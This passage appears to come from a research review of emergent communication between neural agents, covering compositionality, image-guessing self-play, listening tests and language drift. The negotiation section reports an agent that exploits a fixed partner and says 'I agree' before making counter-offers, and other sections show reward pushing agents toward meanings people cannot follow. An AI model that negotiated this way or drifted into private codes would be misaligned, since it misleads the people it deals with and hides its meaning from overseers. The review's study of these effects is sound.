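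Conklin and Smith, in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, reply that such codes are compositional and that the measures are too strict. Human languages have synonyms, words with several meanings, flexible word order, and irregular forms such as the English "went", which combines an action and a tense that "goed" would keep separate. All of these lower scores like posdis, but English is still considered compositional.

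*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) gives a longer account of the work, in which agents communicate about 15,625 simple events, such as "Ollie loves Osgood". Among the smallest networks, the run with the freest word order had a posdis of only 0.26, yet its code usually put the verb near the start, the subject in the middle and the object at the end. Regular codes generalised better early in training, but this advantage faded once all the codes were regular enough for the task. Larger networks produced more variable codes but generalised no worse.

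The reply makes a good case that low scores can hide structure. It is less convincing as proof that generalisation requires compositionality, because it assumes this from the start and then takes the agents' good generalisation as a sign that their language is compositional. It also doesn't show that the unreadable codes in Task & Talk have hidden structure. The pairs 14–31 and 40–1 are synonyms, but each stands for a whole object, a red filled triangle, and the code that contains them failed on most new objects.

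Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, agree with the reply. They also cite a study in which people, small networks and the language model GPT-3 all learned artificial languages and generalised better from the more structured ones. That is evidence that structure helps a learner given a finished language, but two agents building a code together are in a different situation.

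Chaabouni and colleagues found the same benefit for new listeners. They froze senders whose codes generalised well and trained new receivers on those codes. For receivers with the original design, posdis correlated with learning speed at 0.87 and with accuracy on new objects at 0.80. For a simpler type of network, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50. The benefit may depend on the task. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), Kharitonov and Baroni constructed tasks in which a non-compositional language was as easy to learn as a compositional one, or easier.

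For a human partner, the results on new listeners matter more than those on generalisation between the original agents. Agents that have trained together can share a complicated code without difficulty, but a person has to learn it without having taken part in that training. Chaabouni and colleagues say they found the more entangled codes hard to analyse, even though they had every message.

### Conditions that favour compositional codes

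Task & Talk suggests that a small vocabulary is the main requirement, but results from other games differ. In the larger worlds that Chaabouni and colleagues tested, agents needed more possible messages than there were objects just to master the training set. They needed at least six times as many on average, or close to it, although a perfectly compositional code would have needed no more messages than objects.

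Talebirad and colleagues report a similar problem with language models that invent a code for eight objects. When there were exactly eight possible signals, most runs either succeeded or got stuck. If two objects end up with the same signal, the agents can easily fix this when there are spare signals, but with only eight, both agents have to find and agree on the one left unused. A small vocabulary can therefore rule out codebooks but also make it harder to agree on any code.

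Network capacity may matter too. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) expected compositional codes to emerge only in networks of intermediate capacity, since a network that is too small can't learn the code and one that is too large can memorise everything. They found evidence for the lower limit but not the upper one. *Information Structure in Mappings* found that larger networks have more variable codes, which suggests that extra capacity makes codes less regular but still usable for new objects.

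Dividing the information among several senders is another way to encourage structure. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), each sender sees only some of the frames of a scene. Codes were compositional in 54 percent of runs with two senders and in all runs with three or four. A single sender with as many possible messages as four combined developed a compositional code in only 35 percent of runs, so the size of the channel doesn't explain the difference. The method partly builds in the result, because each sender contributes its own part of the message.

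According to Galke and Raviv, the most reliable method is to reset agents' parameters periodically, as Cogswell and colleagues did by replacing agents. A larger population alone doesn't consistently help, but it did in studies where agents learned at different speeds or where each agent both spoke and listened. Q-Bot and A-Bot, by contrast, always keep the same roles.

### Agents that forage together

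In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), every agent both speaks and listens. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid that contains two items with different scores. Each agent can see only the cells around it and the score of one item, and can't see the other agent. To succeed, they must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each agent sends one of four symbols that have no meaning at first. Success earns both agents +1 plus a bonus for speed, and failure earns −1.

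Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues report that compositionality emerged without the restrictions of Task & Talk. Their agents had memory, and each could send any of 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences over a ten-step episode. Compositionality increased with population size up to about 6 agents when each trained only with others, and up to about 12 to 15 when agents also trained with copies of themselves. But the highest score came from two agents that trained with each other and with their own copies. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a code may be too specialised for other partners.

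This result can be consistent with that of Kottur and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. The foraging study uses topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two meanings differ and how much their messages differ. Suppose an agent repeats a symbol more often the higher an item's score is. Similar scores then get similar messages, which raises topographic similarity even though no symbol stands for a part of the meaning that other messages could reuse. In the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, only 11 percent of codes with topographic similarity above 0.5 reached accuracy above 80 percent on new combinations, compared with 90 percent for positional disentanglement (posdis).

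The foraging agents were tested on new scores, but these lay between scores from training, such as 12 between 10 and 15. Unlike Task & Talk, this doesn't test whether agents can combine known parts in new ways. The messages do carry information about the world, since simple classifiers could predict an item's position and score from them better than chance. These results are good evidence that agents in a richer environment develop messages with some structure, but weak evidence that they develop words a person could learn one by one.

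The same study shows how private an invented language can be. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7 percent of episodes, but when Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired an agent with an exact copy of itself, success fell to 6.5 percent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. When three agents trained together, they succeeded in 97.7 percent of episodes with each other and 94.4 percent with copies of themselves, because each agent's messages had to work for more than one listener. In a ring of 15 agents, where each trained with its two neighbours and with itself, pairs succeeded less often the farther apart they were on the ring.

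## What self-play improved, and how much the dialogue contributed

Das and colleagues tested their agents on about 9,500 photographs that neither agent had seen in self-play. Each game started from a computer-written caption and ran for ten rounds. By round ten, the pair trained with self-play beat the supervised pair by more than 3 points of percentile rank, or nearly 300 places in a set of this size.

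They also trained three versions of the pair, each with one part frozen after supervised pretraining. In two, only one agent could adapt its words. In the third, both could, but Q-Bot's regression layer, which makes the guess, stayed fixed. The fully trained pair beat all three, so it seems to help if both agents adapt, and part of the gain came from better guessing with the regression layer. But no version trained only the regression layer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain required any change in the dialogue.

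The supervised pair declined after two or three rounds, as did all three partly frozen versions, but the fully trained pair did not. Das and colleagues suggest that agents trained with self-play can steer away from bad stretches of dialogue. In the skiing game, the self-play pair still asks about trees three times and buildings three times, but it alternates between them and then moves on.

### Answers to human questions

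A-Bot's answers to people improved much less. For each human question in VisDial, A-Bot ranks 100 candidate answers by the probability it assigns them. The mean reciprocal rank in the table is the average of 1 divided by the human answer's rank, so it gives most weight to answers near the top.

| Training of A-Bot | Mean rank (lower is better) | Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
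| Supervised only | 21.83 | 0.436 |
| Self-play, Q-Bot frozen | 21.52 | 0.428 |
| Self-play, regression layer frozen | 21.54 | 0.432 |
| Full self-play | 21.54 | 0.428 |
| Self-play with human answers mixed in, Q-Bot frozen | 21.13 | 0.437 |

Full self-play moved the human answer up by 0.29 places on average, but the reciprocal rank got slightly worse. Das and colleagues argue that A-Bot's new answers may be correct without matching what the person said, though they acknowledge that the more detailed answers are sometimes inaccurate. Some of the new answers are correct in this way, but the supplement also shows plain mistakes. When asked what else is in a kitchen, the self-play A-Bot answers "Toilet, toilet, toilet and top of toilet paper". In a game about a cracker with cheese, Q-Bot asks what kind of donut it is, and A-Bot replies that it is plain with sugar on it.

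The last row of the table is for an A-Bot that kept learning from human answers while also learning from the game's reward. It had the best scores on both measures, but it gained only 0.7 places out of 100.

### Repetition and the plateau

Murahari and colleagues found that even the self-play pair's guesses stopped improving and then declined after a few rounds. They blamed repeated exchanges, which tell Q-Bot nothing new and may push useful context out of its memory. Because Q-Bot's successive states were too similar, they added a term to its training that rewards change. If sₜ is Q-Bot's state after round t and ‖sₜ‖ is the length of that vector, the change is

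Δₜ = | ‖sₜ₋₁‖ − ‖sₜ‖ |

and the term for each round is

f(Δₜ) = 0.5 · Δₜ² if Δₜ < 0.1, and 0.1 · (Δₜ − 0.05) otherwise

In practice this is a bonus, because training maximises the sum of f over the rounds, though Murahari and colleagues call it a penalty on similar states. A change in length of 0.04 adds 0.0008 to the sum, and a change of 0.3 adds 0.025. They used the bonus in both supervised pretraining and self-play. During self-play they also kept supervision for at least the first four rounds of each dialogue, whereas Das and colleagues phased it out completely.

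The formula compares only the lengths of the vectors, so they overstate the case when they argue that Q-Bot can earn the bonus only by having a different exchange from the one before. Two very different states can have the same length, and a state's length could in principle change after a repeated question. An earlier version compared the directions of the vectors and failed for a similar reason. The network learned to flip the direction after every round, and its questions repeated in alternate rounds.

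The final version worked better, as these results on new photographs show:

| Training | Different questions per ten-round dialogue | Questions that never occurred in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.57 | 51 |
| Self-play, method of Das and colleagues | 6.70 | 71 |
| Supervised, with bonus | 7.45 | 146 |
| Self-play, with bonus | 8.19 | 449 |

Self-play alone barely reduced repetition here, so the more varied dialogues that Das and colleagues observed may not be typical. The bonus reduced repetition even without self-play, and combining the two reduced it most. Q-Bot repeated a question from two rounds earlier in only 15 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the supervised pair, so it does not seem to have relied on alternating between two questions to earn the bonus.

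The pairs trained with the bonus were also significantly better at guessing the image. People rated the dialogues of the self-play pair with the bonus as more consistent, fluent and detailed than those of either pair without it. They were judging how the dialogues read, so their ratings don't show that A-Bot would give a person better answers.

Murahari and colleagues found that training A-Bot with more varied questions did not make it significantly better at answering human questions than the older method did. They had hoped the variety would improve its answers by exposing it to more visual concepts. The mean rank of the human answer was 19.35 with the new method and 19.34 with the older one on the validation images, and 18.96 and 19.15 respectively on the test images.

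### Rewarding new parts of the picture

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2021) argued in *Modeling Explicit Concerning States for Reinforcement Learning in Visual Dialogue* that changes in Q-Bot's state don't reliably show whether a question covers anything new in the picture, because the state contains only text. Their A-Bot used an attention mechanism to weight 10 to 100 detected objects by their relevance to the question and the dialogue so far. They computed two extra rewards from these weights.

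The diversity reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this round's weights and the last round's, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It doesn't prevent Q-Bot from alternating between two topics, so the informativity reward is 1 if the question adds at least one object to those covered so far and 0 otherwise.

To decide which objects a question covers, Xu and colleagues rescale the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and count every object above 0.6 as covered. Suppose a picture has five objects with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The rescaled weights are 1, 0.71, 0.29, 0.14 and 0, so the question covers the first two objects. If the next question covers the second and third, it earns the reward because the third object is new.

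They compared the rewards on about 2,000 validation images, where one percentile point is worth about 20 places:

| Training | Different questions per dialogue | Mean percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.82 | 95.75 |
| Self-play, original reward | 6.15 | 96.17 |
| Original and diversity rewards | 7.22 | 96.36 |
| Original and informativity rewards | 4.86 | 97.35 |
| All three rewards | 8.39 | 96.62 |

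The pair with the least varied questions guessed best. Q-Bot had learned to ask "what else?" early on, and A-Bot responded by listing nearly everything in the picture. Repeating a question therefore doesn't hurt the guess if the answer is new each time. Xu and colleagues prefer combining all three rewards because bots trained that way exchange information step by step, as people do. Six postgraduate students rated those bots' dialogues highest for coherence, relevance, informativeness and detail.

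Self-play with the original reward gained only 0.42 points over supervised training in this comparison, or about eight places. The extra rewards made no significant difference to A-Bot's performance on human questions, where its mean rank was 17.59 with all three rewards and 17.60 with the original one. One weakness of the new rewards is that a question can earn them by drawing A-Bot's attention to a new object, even if A-Bot then says nothing useful about it.

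### How much the guess depends on the dialogue

To find out what Q-Bot's guess relies on, Mironenco and colleagues rebuilt the supervised agents and ran them on 40,000 validation images, replacing every word in either the caption, the questions or the answers with a random word. In a further test, they replaced A-Bot's image features with random numbers.

| Randomised part | Percentile rank after round 1 | After round 10 | Loss at round 10 |
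|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 92.6 | – |
| Image | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.4 |
| Answers | 93.0 | 91.7 | 0.8 |
| Questions | 92.5 | 89.6 | 3.0 |
| Caption | 50.0 | 52.5 | 40.1 |

(They calculated the losses before rounding.)

Without a usable caption, Q-Bot started at chance and gained only 2.5 points from ten rounds of dialogue. With the caption, it lost almost nothing when A-Bot was blind or gave nonsense answers. A loss of 0.8 points among 40,000 images is still about 320 places in the ranking, but the loss from random captions is about 16,000 places.

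Random questions did more damage than random answers, which is odd. The random questions went to A-Bot, and if they affected Q-Bot only through A-Bot's answers, random answers should have been at least as harmful. Perhaps fluent answers to the wrong question mislead Q-Bot more than obvious nonsense does, or perhaps the random questions also entered Q-Bot's own record of the dialogue.

Random words are unlike anything in the training data, so they may confuse a network as well as deprive it of information. Mironenco and colleagues therefore also tried swapping A-Bot's "yes" and "no". These answers make up over a third of the responses, so swapping them should change Q-Bot's guess a lot if it relies on them, but the percentile rank changed by less than 0.3 points. In one game about a stop sign, they gave Q-Bot false or useless answers throughout, and the true image stayed close to its original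 rank of 97th out of about 40,000. In another game, rewriting an uninformative caption moved the true image from about 9,000th place to about 50th.

Mironenco and colleagues tested only supervised agents, so their results don't show whether self-play teaches Q-Bot to use the answers. Testoni and colleagues provide some evidence by running the released agents of Das and colleagues and comparing Q-Bot's guess from the caption alone with its guess after ten rounds of dialogue. The table also includes their own questioner, which rereads the caption, and the questioner of Lee and colleagues, which chooses questions by expected information gain.

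| Questioner | Caption alone | After ten rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Q-Bot | 89.11 | 91.19 | +2.08 |
| Self-play Q-Bot | 95.72 | 95.43 | −0.29 |
| Testoni and colleagues | 89.38 | 95.54 | +6.16 |
| Lee and colleagues, best version | 88.50 | 97.45 | +8.95 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 94.19 for the self-play Q-Bot after ten rounds. This is probably a slip, because it matches the score with human-written captions.)

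The self-play Q-Bot was 6.6 points ahead of the supervised one before asking any questions, and 4.2 points ahead at the end. So in the released agents, self-play improved the guess from the caption, and the dialogue added nothing on average. This conflicts with the early improvement that Das and colleagues reported, possibly because Testoni and colleagues used a version with more self-play training and higher scores than the agents in the original paper.

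The better guess from the caption more likely comes from the regression training that continues alongside REINFORCE than from the reward, which counts only improvement over Q-Bot's guess before the dialogue. In a related experiment in their supplement, Das and colleagues trained the supervised Q-Bot further on a single task, guessing images from human dialogues. When tested on such dialogues, it did significantly better than both the original supervised Q-Bot and the self-play one. They attribute this partly to Q-Bot no longer having to learn to produce questions at the same time.

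Testoni and colleagues also found that the guesser can do well without any dialogue. With a sentence encoder pretrained on other text, a guesser given only the human-written caption reached 96.90 percent. Without that encoder, guessers trained only on captions or only on dialogues stayed at chance, while one trained on both reached 94.92 percent. They conclude that the dialogues mainly help the network learn language during training and add little information about the particular image at test time.

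The caption may leave the questioner too little to find out. *Dialog without Dialog Data* left the caption out of its guessing game for this reason. In GuessWhat?!, REINFORCE changed only the questions while the guesser and answerer stayed fixed, so the gain had to come through the dialogue. Lee and colleagues' result also shows that dialogue can add a lot even with a caption, although their questioner is given a list of candidate images.

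### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the other agent's behaviour. Formally, an agent with observation o and policy π listens if there is some message m for which

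‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where 0 stands for an empty message and the bars measure the difference in expected behaviour.

Suppose half the pictures contain people, and A-Bot always correctly says whether a picture does. Its answers carry one bit of information about the picture, which is positive signalling. If Q-Bot makes the same guess after "yes" as after "no", there is no positive listening. One game in the study by Mironenco and colleagues comes close to this. When they replaced the image with noise, A-Bot's answers about a man's hat changed from "yes" to "no", but the true image's rank did not noticeably change.

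A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening by the causal influence of communication. This measure uses the same formula, but a is now the listener's action. The probabilities come from an intervention in which the experimenter holds the situation fixed, inserts each possible message in turn and records how the listener's action probabilities change.

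They showed why both measures are necessary by training two agents with REINFORCE on simple games. In each round, both agents saw a new table of random payoffs, sent each other one symbol and then chose an action. Their interests overlapped only partly, unlike those of Q-Bot and A-Bot. One agent clearly learned to signal what it was about to do, and speaker consistency was 0.202 in games with two actions. But in 89 percent of these games, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's action. With eight actions, this was true in 99.9 percent of games.

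Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training with every message replaced by a random symbol before it arrived. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, even though the messages could no longer help either agent, but it fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for its messages and its actions. The signals were therefore a by-product of the shared network, whose internal features already separated situations by the action to take. The listener had little reason to use the signals because it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

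Q-Bot is in a similar position if the caption already gives it most of the information it can use. Lowe and colleagues consider task success an adequate measure in referential games, where the agents only send and receive signals. The caption weakens that argument for the image-guessing game, because Q-Bot can score well without using the answers. People identify the picture more easily from the self-play dialogues than from the supervised ones, so the self-play dialogues do seem to carry additional information, whether or not Q-Bot uses it.

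In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) added separate training biases towards signalling and listening, which made it easier for agents to learn to communicate.

### Newer tests

A simple way to test whether agents listen to each other is to replace all their messages with a constant. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) did this with trained agents on a grid, and their success rate fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent. When the agents could see only part of the grid, it fell from 31.9 to 30.3 percent. The paper concludes that the agents actively use the messages, but most of their success evidently doesn't depend on them. Lowe and colleagues warn that removing messages can make a network fail merely because the input is unfamiliar.

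Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, avoid this problem by replacing a message with a real one from the wrong example. They studied pairs of language models in which one passes its internal vectors to the other, which then answers a question. The total effect of communication splits into two parts:

(own message − no message) = (other example's message − no message) + (own message − other example's message)

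The last term measures the effect of the message's specific content. For the smaller of two models on school mathematics problems, receiving any message lowered the score by 6.17 percentage points and the right content raised it by 5.17. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a total of −1.00 point. On harder problems, the total gain was 15.00 points. A message about the wrong problem still produced 8.33 of those points, and the right content added the other 6.67. That test had only 60 problems, and the uncertainty interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50.

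The equivalent test in the image-guessing game would give Q-Bot A-Bot's answers to the same questions about a different photograph. The answers would still be in A-Bot's usual English, so any drop in performance would come from their content. Zhang and Emu also compare the sender's message with one the receiver writes itself. On the school problems, the smaller model did at least as well with its own message as with the sender's, so useful content is not always evidence that a second agent is useful.

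*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tests whether the receiver listens in games where language models exchange numbers. It measures how strongly the receiver's choice depends on the most frequent symbol in the message, and compares this with the same measure after whole sets of messages are shuffled between runs. The receivers' choices were related to the real messages, while random numbers presented in the same way had no effect. Even a listener that passes such tests may not share the speaker's meaning, as the agents in *Successful Misunderstandings* show.

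In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) study when asking questions helps. In their lookup task, one language model holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. The messages delivered in each case could total at most 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Under this limit, the models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second model began by asking about the entry, but only 74 when the model with the table had to send entries without knowing which one mattered. When both models knew which entry mattered, they answered all 100 correctly with or without the question. Asking first also had no advantage when a compact code let the whole table fit into one message.

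However, the reader still made mistakes when the message was complete. With 1,024 entries in the compact code, it received the entire table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, compared with all 25 when it asked first. Given more room to reason, it also got all 25 right from the full table, so its earlier errors came from failing to use information it already had.

In the toy world of Das and colleagues, only Q-Bot knew which two attributes mattered, so A-Bot needed its questions to find out. With photographs, A-Bot already has the caption and the whole dialogue, and Q-Bot has no private task. A question can still help direct A-Bot's next short answer, but a long description could give Q-Bot the same information. Consistent with this, the agents of Xu and colleagues guessed best when Q-Bot asked "what else?" and A-Bot described the rest of the picture.

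## Why reward pulls learned English away from human use

Suppose Q-Bot asks what colour a bus is. A-Bot sees a red bus and answers "red", and Q-Bot's guess moves 3 closer to the true image, so the reward is +3. Suppose both agents then swap the words "red" and "blue" in everything they say and understand. A-Bot answers "blue", Q-Bot takes this to mean red and makes the same guess as before, and the reward is again +3. If only one agent makes the swap, Q-Bot's guess moves towards a blue bus and ends up, say, 1 further from the true image, so the reward is -1.

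| | Q-Bot understands the words as in English | Q-Bot understands them the other way round |
|---|---|---|
| **A-Bot uses the words as in English** | +3 | −1 |
| **A-Bot uses them the other way round** | −1 | +3 |

A person who talks to the swapped A-Bot gets the wrong colour every time, but the reward does not register this.

The same argument applies to any consistent relabelling of the vocabulary, because Q-Bot's guesses and their distances from the true image stay the same. With 7,826 words, English is one of 7,826! equally rewarded languages, a number with more than 27,000 digits. The choice among them is as arbitrary as the choice of lantern code in Lewis's game. The captions weaken this symmetry a little because they stay in ordinary English. With a relabelled vocabulary, Q-Bot would have to read "red" one way in the caption and another way in the answers, which a network can learn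 to do, but it is an extra thing to learn.

The symmetry doesn't show that the agents will leave English, only that they would lose nothing by it. Let p be the probability that A-Bot uses the two words as in English, and q the probability that Q-Bot understands them that way. From the table, the expected reward is

J = 3 − 4p − 4q + 8pq

and it changes with p at the rate 8q − 4. If pretraining has brought q to 0.9, the rate is +3.2, so self-play makes A-Bot use the words in the English way more consistently. If q is 0.4, the rate is −0.8 and A-Bot moves towards the swapped meanings. Self-play therefore strengthens whichever meaning is already ahead. Rare or poorly learned words are most at risk, because a few lucky exchanges can tip them.

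Grammar can degrade for a different reason. Because every word in an answer gets the same credit, a reward of +3 for "the bus bus is red" also makes the repetition more probable. As long as Q-Bot picks up "red", the reward doesn't penalize the mistake.

Three things can hold the language in place:

- **The initial weights** start the agents near English, but each update can take them further away.
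- **Human data** adds a loss that does get worse when the agents swap words, as long as training on it continues.
- **A partner that doesn't change** keeps q fixed. If q stays at 0.9, A-Bot always does better with the English meanings. But this protects only the distinctions that matter to the partner. If a frozen Q-Bot understands "bus red" as well as "the bus is red", A-Bot still has no reason to be grammatical.

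### Three kinds of drift

Linguists also use "drift" for changes in human languages. Brandizzi cites Edward Sapir, who described these as cumulative shifts in a particular direction. Human speakers usually change along with the people around them, but someone who meets A-Bot took no part in the conversations that changed its language.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift. Its examples come from a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out.

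| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message is no longer fluent or grammatical | "it is camping camping", and so on | A language model trained on human text gives the message a low probability |
| Semantic | The words no longer describe the target correctly | "tree" for the ground | A model that captions images gives the message a low probability for this image |
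| Pragmatic | A person interprets the message differently from the way the speaker assumes | "Mike has a hat", when this is true of both scenes | The trained listener succeeds more often than people do |

Semantic drift, such as swapping "red" and "blue", leaves the grammar intact. Pragmatic drift is the hardest to detect automatically. "Mike has a hat" is good English and true, but the speaker and listener may have come to use it to indicate, say, a yellow hat, which a person has no way of knowing.

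### A translation game with English in the middle

People can answer a question about a photograph in many ways, so a change in A-Bot's wording doesn't prove that its language has drifted. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) therefore uses a game in which it is known what each message should mean. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English message. Agent B sees only this message and has to produce the German translation of the French sentence. As in the image-guessing game, one agent needs information from the other and English is the channel, although neither agent asks questions.

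Both agents first learn to translate by training on TED talks. The game then uses captions of 30,000 photographs, each available in French, English and German. Agent A learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that Agent B assigns to the correct German sentence. Agent B learns to predict that sentence from Agent A's message by ordinary supervised training. The translation agents don't train on the English captions. Lee and colleagues measure drift by the BLEU score of Agent A's messages against those captions, and success at the task by the BLEU score of the German translations.

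They compare this reward with two extended versions:

- Task reward: R = log p_B(German | message)
- With a language model: R + β₁ · log p_LM(message)
- With a language model and grounding: R + β₁ · log p_LM(message) + β₂ · log p_G(image | message)

The term p_LM comes from a language model trained on human English and measures the message's fluency. The grounding term p_G comes from a model trained to match photographs with English captions and measures how well the message identifies the photograph. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the added terms count. Agent A was not rewarded for ending its messages, and they became extremely long, so Lee and colleagues limited them to the length of the French sentence.

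| Training during the game | BLEU of English messages | BLEU of German translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent B only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same with grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task reward and language model (photo captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
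| The same with grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points and the English score fell by 14.8 points, more than half its starting value. Training only Agent B raised the German score by 6.1 points, so letting Agent A change its English added only about 2 more.

The agents with both added terms kept most of their English and also produced better German than those with only the task reward, so drifting from English did not give the agents a better code for the task. REINFORCE has to search an enormous number of possible messages, and the added terms likely help by keeping it near messages that already work.

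The drifted messages also repeated words needlessly. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, Agent A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and kept repeating "table". Agent B's German sentence still described an older man looking at the table, but in a black shirt. Since the message had no word for "man" or "jacket", Agent B probably filled in part of the sentence from what captions usually contain.

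In one model, Agent A also started to use "punk" for "child", doing so in 15 of the 35 validation examples whose human English caption contained "child". Agent B correctly produced the German for "a child is sitting on a rock" from the message "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". No training text had linked "punk" with children, so the agents must have created this meaning during the game. Captions rarely need the word "punk" for anything else, so the agents could reassign it with almost no loss in performance.

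### Fluent messages can still lose their meaning

The language-model reward repaired grammar far better than meaning. Lee and colleagues looked at English reference translations of TED talks and counted how often Agent A produced the same word when the reference contained a word of a given type:

| Type of word | Task reward | With language model | With language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
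| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The language model brought back the small grammatical words but barely changed the nouns and verbs, and adjectives became less accurate. The fluency term depends only on the message, not on the French sentence or the photograph, so leaving out "black" before "jacket" doesn't lower the fluency score and may even raise it. In an extreme hypothetical example from Lee and colleagues, agents use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In the real example with the old man, the language-model version dropped "black" and added stray quotation marks, while the grounded version was "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

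A fluency reward can still protect some meaning indirectly. The language model trained on photo captions worked better than the one trained on Wikipedia, perhaps because it favours words that suit photographs. Adding grounding to a language model raised the English score by a further 1.1 to 2.0 points. The gain was small compared with the variation between runs, and each setting had only three runs, but it appeared with all four language models that Lee and colleagues tried. Grounding without a language model helped the English very little, probably because a model that matches captions with photographs can recognise the right picture from a jumble of suitable words.

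### Drift in negotiation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports drift in a game where the agents' interests only partly coincide. Two agents negotiate over five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then trained with REINFORCE, using the agent's own score as the reward.

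Lewis and colleagues report that when both agents kept learning, their language diverged from human English, though they didn't measure by how much. They limited the divergence by training only one agent on reward, while its partner remained the fixed model that imitated people. They also gave the learning agent one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. They didn't test the two measures separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

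With both in place, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. This rise may not mean worse English, because an agent that bargains harder will assign lower probability to some human messages. In another test, the agent ranked the real human message among 2,083 candidates. The average rank was 522 before reinforcement learning and 518 after it, so this test showed no sign of drift.

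But a fixed partner has its own weaknesses, and the agent learned to exploit them. Against the imitation model, it averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an agent trained only by imitation. Against people, it averaged 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitation agent, and it reached a deal in 67.3 percent of negotiations, compared with 76.5 percent. The agents trained or programmed to maximise their score often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Lewis and colleagues say that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people, but this agent did so only in the negotiations that ended in a deal, where it averaged 6.4 against 6.2.

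A version that also simulated possible continuations before speaking sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from human dialogues that such words usually come just before the end of a dialogue, and therefore predicted that they would help its offer succeed. This behavior fits the definition of pragmatic drift, even though the agent had a fixed partner and continued to train on human dialogues.

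### The "secret language" story

In July 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two bots after they invented their own language. In a now-famous exchange, Bob said "I can can I I everything else" and Alice replied "Balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times.

Facebook had disclosed the drift a month earlier, when it announced the research and explained that it kept the second model fixed because the agents otherwise developed their own language for negotiating. When the fact-checking site Snopes asked about the reports, Mike Lewis replied, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Lewis explained that the researchers had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, not for good English. They wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the training and stopped the experiments in which the language had drifted.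 Dhruv Batra, who worked on both this study and the image-guessing game, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post quoted by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site.

Some later accounts exaggerate how well the drifted language worked. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate. Lewis and colleagues published no evidence that it was shorter or led to better deals, though Batra suggested how such a code could work, with a bot repeating a word five times to ask for five items. In the translation game, the drifted English was repetitive and less successful than the constrained English.

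Kahn's contrast with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that prompted similar headlines in early 2026, is more convincing. The agents there were no longer in training when they posted about private channels, so reward could not have been changing their language. Kahn thinks they were mostly imitating human writing, including science fiction, and that some posts reflected users' instructions.

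### Why one image-guessing pair drifted more than another

Das and colleagues' published self-play dialogues are repetitive and sometimes wrong, but most are recognisable English. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, but their single pair's dialogue became ungrammatical and incoherent. They write that Das and colleagues had already noticed agents quickly departing from natural language. They may mean Das and colleagues' warning that the pair can suddenly diverge if the switch to self-play is too abrupt, although that warning is about one bad question or answer derailing the dialogue.

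| | Das and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised pretraining | 15 epochs | 15 epochs |
| Gradual switch to self-play | 10 epochs | 10 epochs |
| Dataset | VisDial v0.5 | VisDial v0.9, which is larger |
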